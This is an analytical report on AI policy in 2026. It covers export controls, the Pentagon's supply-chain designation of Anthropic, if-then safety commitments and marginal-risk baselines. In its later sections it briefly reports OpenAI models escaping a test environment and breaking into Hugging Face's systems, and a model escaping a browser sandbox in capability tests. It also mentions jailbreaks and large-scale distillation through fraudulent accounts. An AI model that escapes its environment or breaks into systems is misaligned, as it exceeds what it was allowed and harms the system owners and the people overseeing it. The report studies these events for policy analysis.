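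The pause extended well beyond AI. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, Koren and Spicher (2026) found that Commerce added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none from October 2025 until at least late June 2026. In September 2025, Commerce had extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, an estimated 20,000 in China alone. After Trump met Xi Jinping in October, it suspended that rule for a year. A company's absence from the list is therefore very weak evidence that American officials consider it harmless.

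The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, and the law bars it from contracting with them. The June 2026 version, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, gives a short reason for each entry. It lists Tencent only for being "indirectly affiliated" with the People's Liberation Army, and Alibaba and Baidu for ties to the industry ministry and to the agency that supervises state-owned companies. None of the reasons mentions an AI model. The list also includes carmakers and solar panel makers, but not Z.ai.

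This evidence may be enough to decide whom the Pentagon should buy from, since a buyer can reasonably avoid a supplier with ties to a rival's army. It does not show that Alibaba's models are dangerous or that Alibaba could build dangerous ones. A company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider by offering evidence that the stated ties don't exist or have ended, but good safety-test results would not help its case.

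### What GLM-5.3 shows about the listing

Commerce listed Z.ai 19 months before the company announced GLM-5.3. The listing did not stop Z.ai from building the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had tested.

The listing may still have delayed GLM-5.3. Suppose it halved Z.ai's compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the delay under the simple formula given earlier would be $\ln 2 / \ln 12 = 0.28$ years, or a little over three months. Without the listing, GLM-5.3 would then have appeared in May instead of August. The August announcement alone is not enough to tell whether the listing caused such a delay.

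The effect of the listing is probably small. Chinese companies had already needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023, even for their offices and data centres abroad (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The listing also did little to restrict smuggled chips or chips rented overseas, and Z.ai could use Huawei's chips, which are compatible with its GLM-5 model. GLM-5.3 was made by further training an existing base model, which usually takes much less compute than training a new one.

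GLM-5.3 also doesn't show whether Commerce was right about Z.ai's military work, because a company could build a model this good, or a much worse one, with or without military customers. Evidence on that would have to come from Z.ai's contracts, funding and staff.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon also acted against Anthropic. Its officials thought that the company's models might not help the American armed forces enough, whereas Commerce officials thought that they might help foreign attackers too much.

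Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the court's opinion.

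On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one, under a 2018 procurement security law, to uphold the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This concern called for a judgment about the developer, because testing the current Claude could not settle what Anthropic might change later. The ruling does not establish that Anthropic would have made such a change, since a fear can be reasonable even if the feared event is unlikely.

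In August, a California judge had reached a very different conclusion about a parallel designation under another law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" and finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still undecided on November 20, though Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

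Hegseth treated the June letter on Fable 5 as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. But a jailbreak that makes a model too willing to help attackers isn't evidence that its developer would make it refuse soldiers. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If true, these reports make it harder to believe that the company is generally unwilling to support such work, though they don't refute the Pentagon's fear.

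### Controls on chips

Chip controls are the main US policy aimed at capacity. They apply to all companies based in China, regardless of what their models can do or whether they build any. The justification is that having fewer advanced chips will cause Chinese developers to build dangerous systems later, or to build fewer of them. That could be true even if every Chinese model released so far were harmless.

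In 2026 the government both loosened and tightened these controls. Until January, the Commerce Department normally refused licences to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. It now decides case by case, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. The seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit to independent testing in the United States, and check who will use the chips, including remote users. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes these conditions.

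A second rule, published on November 19, covers the rentals that American rules had generally allowed. It requires data centres anywhere to have a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on publication, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, so the data-centre requirement may not apply until February.

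If the January rule led to sales of a million H200s, China's stock of AI compute would grow by about half. Based on the earlier formula and growth rates, a rough estimate is that a typical Chinese developer would then reach a given capability about two months sooner. If Chinese companies rent 450,000 H100-equivalents abroad, losing them all would delay them by only about one month on average. The delay would vary widely, because a start-up that rents three quarters of its compute could be set back nearly seven months, while a company with its own data centres would not be delayed.

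On these assumptions, the January rule could speed up Chinese developers more than the November rule slows them down. But sales may fall well short of a million, and the rental figure is a guess. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits, but did not estimate how far it would set back any developer.

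Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' lag to both chip controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A Chinese laboratory's lag is therefore poor evidence of how well the controls work unless the analyst can separate the two causes.

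Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, called the June letter "baffling". He contrasted the administration's willingness to loosen chip controls for China with its refusal to let close allies use Anthropic's models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The contrast is sharper because Anthropic can withdraw a model on its servers from a foreign user in minutes, while a chip shipped to China will probably stay there.

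### From a flawed model to a hostile country

Three influential proposals on Chinese AI move from facts about models to claims about developers or the Chinese state. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, wrote the first two.

In his report for CNAS, Remler wants Commerce to publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Speed matters for warning defenders, and he complains that existing reports came out weeks or months after the technical work was finished. But three days leave little time to catch mistakes like the one that made Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 far too low. A government could meet the deadline by publishing a provisional finding, as long as it clearly stated that a low score was not yet meaningful.

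Remler also argues for measuring risk in absolute terms, by what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail American ones. This is sound advice for a hospital or power company, for the reasons given earlier. But he supports it partly with a relative finding, that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether the danger is large. If the American rate were 0.1%, DeepSeek's would be 1.2%, a minor problem, but if it were 5%, DeepSeek's would be 60%, which would make its agents useless for sensitive work.

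Remler traces the gravest risks to China's political system, which he says builds, shapes and deploys the models. He cites laws such as China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services, and concludes that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. This is evidence of what the state could make a developer do, but it doesn't show that the state has planted anything in a given model. It is also irrelevant to the risk from a criminal in another country who downloads the weights. Remler does ask for separate products to answer separate questions. Besides the 72-hour assessments, he wants Commerce to publish a report twice a year on the state of China's AI industry.

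In Just Security two months later, he went further and called for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". His evidence about models was that their safeguards are consistently weak. One DeepSeek model had complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams. Weak safeguards are a good reason to warn users and defenders, but a developer with fewer chips won't necessarily build better safeguards and might spend less on them. The case for restricting the developers depends instead on his claims that they use smuggled chips, rent data centres to avoid American rules, distil American models and supply the Chinese military. Those claims could justify restrictions even if the models had excellent safeguards.

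The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China published a joint report in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. When the chairmen announced the inquiry in April, they already identified the AI models by country, saying that two American companies threatened critical infrastructure by building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*).

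Some of the report's argument is about released models and is well supported. The committees point to GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits and warn that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models trail American ones by six months in cyber capabilities. They base this on one comparison, with Mythos Preview, which came five months earlier. Epoch AI's October estimate of the cyber lag was still six to seven months.

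The committees also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm from a released model than any simulation provides. The break-ins are weak evidence of what DeepSeek or the Chinese government intended, since the tool and the model were available to other people too.

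The committees turn to developers when they write that a company using a model also takes on the influence of those who trained it, and that "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing." They add that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This is possible because a developer can train a model to behave badly only in rare circumstances. But if a bad test result counts against Chinese models and a good one doesn't count in their favour, testing cannot change the conclusion. The committees would then need evidence about the developer, such as instructions from the state or a hidden behaviour found in one of its earlier models.

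The committees' main analogy is Huawei, whose equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works for cost and dependence, and the committees rightly say that copies of a model are harder to trace than radios. It works less well for control, because a maker of network equipment usually supplies updates for years, while Z.ai cannot alter a copy of GLM-5.3 that runs on an American company's servers. Z.ai could alter a model that customers use through its own service, so the comparison is stronger there.

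The report's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, strengthening defences and punishing unauthorised distillation of American models. Knowing which models are in use and having better defences are sensible whoever built the models, but punishing distillation requires evidence about a particular developer.

### Critics of restriction, and China's view of American models

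Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that all models, American and Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies can offer them on the American market. This would tie the decision to the evidence much more closely than a ban by country does. The requirement would bind companies that host or sell a model, but not a hacker who had downloaded one. The tests also wouldn't show whether a developer was about to build a much stronger model.

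Chatham House has different objections to restrictions on American models. It argues that holding back a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one, and that keeping it from allied governments' safety institutes leaves fewer people able to test it. Allies also saw a risk in relying on American suppliers. After the June letter, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had directed American security agencies to make sure that no company could cut them off in this way.

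Chinese officials object to American controls in general terms. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). But Chinese authorities have made similar judgments about American AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allow American surveillance.

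In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws and complete complex attacks quickly, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Like the American proposals, Chen's warning moves from what models can do to what countries might do with them. Both models he named are American, and their developers restrict who can use their strongest cyber tools. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, and an attacker could use it against a Chinese power station as easily as an American one.

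## What does a conditional statement of risk commit its author to?

Chen warned of what some countries could now do, without estimating how likely any of them was to do it. Other warnings about AI are conditional, such as "if this company gets the chips, it will build a dangerous model". An author can be right about this without knowing whether the company will get the chips. Most readers want to know how likely the danger is, and they can't learn that from the conditional statement alone.

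### From a conditional to a forecast

Suppose that a laboratory called Elm may publish the weights of its next model by the end of 2027. An analyst thinks that if it does, there is a 40% chance that attackers will use one of Elm's models to shut down a hospital's network by the end of 2028. If Elm keeps the weights to itself, the chance is 2%. To forecast the harm, the analyst also needs the chance that Elm will publish. If that is 30%, then

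$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.134$$

The forecast is 13.4%, but a reader who forgets the condition will think the risk is 40%, about three times as high. If Elm has only a 5% chance of publishing, the total risk is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 3.9%, and 40% is about ten times too high. The warning "if Elm publishes, there is a 40% chance of an attack" is the same in both cases. In the second case, almost half of the total risk comes from the possibility that Elm doesn't publish, which the warning doesn't cover.

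If Elm never publishes, nobody will find out whether 40% was a good estimate. An analyst who issues 20 unrelated warnings, each with a condition that has a 5% chance of occurring, should expect to be able to test only one of them. There is a 36% chance that none of the conditions will occur, in which case the analyst will have no errors on record, however bad the warnings were.

The word "could" weakens the claim further. "Attackers will probably use the model" means the chance is above one half, but "Attackers could use the model" is true whether the chance is 40% or 0.4%. No number of years without an attack would disprove the second claim, though a single attack would confirm it. Many authors write "could" because they don't know the probability, but even a wide range, such as 5% to 40%, would give readers more information.

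### Who controls the condition

Elm decides whether to publish, so an analyst estimating the chance that it will has to judge Elm's intentions. Those may change suddenly, perhaps because of the warning. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty when they estimate how soon a country could have a nuclear weapon if it decided to build one.

Other people control some conditions, such as whether Elm gets more chips. A government deciding whether to license the sale has little use for the probability that Elm will get them, because it is about to decide that itself. It needs to compare the risk if it allows the sale with the risk if it refuses, which is the "doing" comparison from the Alder example. A hospital has no say in the sale, so it needs the overall forecast.

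Nobody controls whether scaling continues, meaning whether models keep improving as developers add compute. Investors can stop paying for more compute, but whether the next tenfold increase would improve models depends on the technology. Analysts can estimate the answer from past results, and governments can prepare for either outcome.

### Promises in the form of conditionals

A developer can also use a conditional to promise what it will do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or delay its work until they are ready. Such a promise commits the developer to an action rather than a probability. The developer breaks it by continuing without the safeguards once a model has the capability.

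Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. He suggests that "a substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%. The developer of such a model could offer it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should not even keep the model. Karnofsky sees a case for banning the publication of such a model's weights, but he doesn't settle the question because open models also have large benefits.

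People can agree to such a rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million. Someone who puts the chance of needing them at 30% expects the rule to cost $30 million, and someone who puts it at 5% expects $5 million. Both may accept the rule if they agree that such a model would need the safeguards. In practice the sceptic's expected cost will be somewhat higher than $5 million, because safeguards take time to build and the developer has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

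Checking whether the condition has been met is harder. The ideal experiment would be to have novices make and release a real weapon, so testers use easier substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well hasn't necessarily crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once tests show that a model is near the threshold.

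Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Developer | If a model can… | The developer will… |
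| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, "High" in biology | Give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats | Withhold it until confident that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | Strengthen safeguards during development as well as before release |
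| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those it already has |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |

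Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends on the pace of AI progress. One way to cross it is for the pace to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research explains much of the change. People could still dispute the cause long after the acceleration was obvious, as they have with the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

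Some of Anthropic's conditions also depend on its competitors. It promises to delay its work as needed for safety if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. To judge this, Anthropic must estimate other developers' capacity from outside, which is difficult. A separate promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk. If there were five such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have only a 33% chance of getting it about all five. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, so the promises may rarely bind it.

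### OpenAI's forecast about its own models

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High capability in biology. Its reasoning model o3 was still below that level. The forecast was bolder than most warnings because it was unconditional, but it gave no date or probability and didn't name the models.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach the level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). The headline of Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) omitted "some" and called the models imminent. The Fortune headline on Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (2025) also omitted "some", so it could be read as covering every later model. Heidecke's forecast was only about capability,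 not whether anyone would carry out an attack.

Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High in biology. The company admitted in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High. It explained that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model across it even if none looked important alone.

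The test results were mixed. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median PhD scientist. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that relied on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually got wrong. Seven experts tried a version without refusals for three to five hours each and found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

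OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High that August, again without definitive evidence, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. It later did the same with GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

The forecast came true within a month if "reach High" means that OpenAI treats a model as High. If it means that a model can actually help a novice make a weapon, the evidence on the first two models did not settle whether the forecast came true. OpenAI made the forecast, defined the threshold and decided which models to treat as having crossed it, so its decisions are weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. They are better evidence that it was useful, because OpenAI had introduced early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3 before its own rules required them.

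The answer was clearer for a cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had said that its model Astra might reach the Critical level, and on September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra had. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. A working exploit is direct proof of capability, which biological tests can't safely provide. Deciding that Astra had met the threshold still took some judgment, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a browser and an operating system.

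The finding led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it then released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were good enough, so no outsider checked that it had done what the conditional required.

### Preparing without certainty, warning without risk

The main defence of conditional statements is that people can prepare for a danger without being certain that it will come. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build biological weapons. By February 2026, after an extensive laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) notes that more powerful models are available by the time such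 studies finish. If the company had waited for proof, it would have spent those nine months without the stricter safeguards.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, argues that its models would be easier to jailbreak today if it had not had such a policy. He has an interest in the company's reputation, but he also writes frankly about what went wrong.

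The main complaint about conditionals is that they let an author keep warning without ever being proved wrong. If the condition doesn't occur, nothing tests the warning. If it does occur and no harm follows, the author can say that the harm was only possible, or that safeguards prevented it. Safeguards sometimes do prevent harm, so a lack of attacks can't settle the argument. The complaint is convincing against warnings that give no date or probability, but much weaker against the analyst who gave 40% and a deadline for Elm, because a series of such estimates can turn out to be badly wrong.

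Promises raise a different problem, which is that the author can change them. Until February 2026, many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic then separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the implied promise to pause alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post objected that a developer hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

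Karnofsky replied that his writing had always allowed for exceptions. His 2024 paper does suggest an escape clause for when a developer outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. But the commenter also recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that companies won't keep.

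A promise that would be hard to keep can also bias a developer's judgment of whether its condition has been met. Under the old policy, crossing some of the higher capability thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked those capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Without outside evidence, a developer's claim that it has not crossed a threshold should count for less the more it would lose by crossing.

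Developers may also change the threshold itself. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests. It had concluded that the ability, at the level it originally considered, did not require those safeguards. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change reflects a better understanding of the risk or a wish to avoid the burden of stricter safeguards.

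*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers should honour the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI appeared to deceive. Models have since met or nearly met several of the conditions, and the post calls for a pause. Since nobody made these commitments, there is no dated text to check, and the argument depends on guessing what people would have written. Someone who knows what has happened since 2020 can easily guess conditions that have been met.

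### What a useful conditional contains

A useful conditional includes an observable condition, its probability, a time limit and an action. The analyst could write: "There is a 30% chance that Elm will publish the weights of its next model by the end of 2027. If it does, there is a 40% chance that attackers will use one of Elm's models to shut down a hospital's network by the end of 2028. If it does not, the chance is 2%. The government should pay for emergency backups now."

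Whether the action is sensible can depend on how likely the condition is. Suppose that an attack would cost $50 million, and that a $1 million backup programme would halve the expected loss. If the overall risk is 13.4%, the programme saves $3.35 million on average, well above its price. If the risk is 3.9%, it saves $975,000, slightly less than its price. A government that heard only the conditional figure of 40% would expect to save $10 million and would buy the programme in either case.

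OpenAI's 2025 forecast supported an action but had neither a probability nor a deadline. It also blurred the difference between a model having a capability and being treated as if it did. OpenAI could have made two separate forecasts, such as "There is an 80% chance that by the end of 2025 we will release a model that we treat as High in biology. There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2026 an independent trial will show that one of our models gives novices meaningful help." These numbers are invented, but OpenAI could have supplied its own. Outsiders could have checked the first forecast against OpenAI's announcements, but checking the second would have required a trial judged by someone other than OpenAI.

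## What would have happened without this model or this developer?

A trial of whether a model helps novices needs a second group who work without it, and the result depends on what that group may use instead. Almost any good model will seem dangerous if the second group has only textbooks and a search engine, but almost none will if it has last month's best model. Marginal risk is the difference between the two groups, so a claim about it means little unless the author states what the second group could use.

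### Choosing the baseline

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who called such models dangerous to name a specific threat, estimate how large it already was and how well existing defences dealt with it, and show how much open models added to it. Most research at the time had not done this. For instance, researchers might show that a model can write phishing emails without examining whether the difficulty of writing them had been limiting attacks.

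That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared open-weight models with closed models and with older technology, and recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. It added that publishing another unsafe system is not wise just because others exist.

Suppose a laboratory called Fir is about to publish an open-weight model, and novices who use it complete a simulated attack 25% of the time.

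| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | What Fir's model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4% | 21 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 18% | 7 points |
| The best closed model, with safeguards | 10% | 15 points |
| The best closed model, with a jailbreak | 24% | 1 point |

All four figures are correct, so a critic and Fir can honestly report increases of 21 points and one point, respectively. The most useful baseline is whatever likely attackers would otherwise use. If 70% of them would use the open-weight model, 20% the closed model with its safeguards and 10% the closed model with a jailbreak, their average success rate would be 17% without Fir's model, which adds eight points.

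Anthropic used two baselines in 2026. When it defended Fable 5 in June, it compared the model with other public models. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. The first baseline is suited to deciding whether to withdraw one model, and the second to assessing how AI as a whole has affected crime. But a company would mislead its readers if it chose whichever baseline gave the better headline.

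A closed model belongs in the baseline only if attackers can use it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee stress that GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the general public. Even though Mythos Preview already existed, GLM-5.3 added a great deal to what criminals without access to it could do.

A model's marginal benefit to defenders also depends on what else they could have used. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the models could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000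 recorded events in hours rather than days. GLM-5.2 was weaker on a benchmark, but its marginal benefit here was large because the stronger models wouldn't do the analysis.

### How the baseline creeps

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 2% to the risk that existed just before it, the total risk rises by about 22% ($1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$). After 35 such releases, the risk has doubled. A rule that blocked any model that added more than 5% would have allowed all of them.

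A fixed baseline prevents a model from passing a risk assessment merely because last year's models were nearly as helpful. OpenAI used one in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, which defined the High threshold in biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

However, a fixed baseline is of little help in deciding whether to release a particular model. A mediocre model today may let a novice do much more than a novice could in 2021, but withholding it would change nothing if ten better ones are free to download. An assessor can report both the total increase since 2021 and the part due to this release, for example "22% above the 2021 level, of which this release adds 2%". The first figure is relevant to how much a government should spend on defences, and the second to whether this release should go ahead.

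### If somebody else would release it anyway

Holding a model back delays the danger, even where developers are right to argue, as they often do, that a competitor would soon publish something just as capable.

Suppose Fir's model would cause $10 million of damage a month until hospitals and utilities finish repairing their systems, eight months from now. If Fir publishes today, the damage comes to $80 million. If Fir never publishes and a competitor releases an equivalent in five months, the damage is $30 million, so Fir prevents $50 million of damage by withholding the model. If the competitor is only a week behind, Fir prevents about $2 million. The argument that someone else would release an equivalent anyway is therefore strong when one is already, or almost, available to the same people with no better safeguards, but weak when defenders could make good use of the time before one appears.

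An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after roughly five months. How soon a competitor catches up may also depend on how widely the first developer releases its model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, while Chinese laboratories have repeatedly tried to distil its public models. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, GLM-5.3 or a similar model might have arrived sooner.

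The argument that another developer would have released a similar model anyway becomes an excuse when every developer can use it. Suppose five laboratories could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. For any one laboratory, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. Each can truthfully say that its own release raises the chance of such a model becoming public by only six percentage points. But if all five publish for this reason, the chance rises to 100%, when it would have been zero had they all refrained.

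A government with authority over all five should therefore use a baseline in which none of them publishes. No government has that authority today, since Washington cannot bind Moonshot and Beijing cannot bind OpenAI. But whether Chinese companies keep publishing depends on Beijing, which has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's best models. An American company that publishes because "the Chinese will anyway" could therefore be wrong.

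The same reasoning applies to developers. Without Z.ai, the strongest open-weight model for cyber attacks in September would probably have been Kimi K3, which scored about half as high as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. That gap roughly measures what Z.ai added that month. It would have lasted only until another developer matched GLM-5.3, which would have happened sooner if Z.ai's engineers had worked for its competitors.

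### Safety frameworks that respond to rivals

Some companies have written the replaceability argument into their safety policies. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

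Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, includes a comparison with what would happen without the model in its risk threshold. Its most serious category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If one company's model can already enable that catastrophe, a second company's equally dangerous model does not uniquely enable it.

These clauses have a sensible purpose. If a free model already does a task well, refusing the same task mostly inconveniences honest customers, as Hugging Face found. But the clauses risk letting the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose a company blocks 99% of harmful requests and a rival appears that blocks 90%. If the company relaxes to 91%, it still blocks more than the rival, but nine times as many harmful requests get through as before. Some attackers would have switched to the rival anyway, but others would not have known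 about it or had the hardware to run it.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out a change like this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition is met. The condition also works only for comparable capabilities. GLM-5.3 might justify looser filters on tasks it can do, but not on the attacks that led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical.

### What American companies and agencies say was extracted

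The most disputed counterfactual in this field is whether Chinese developers could have built their recent models without distilling American ones. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and found ways around its access restrictions.

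Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report covered seven laboratories and gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
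| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
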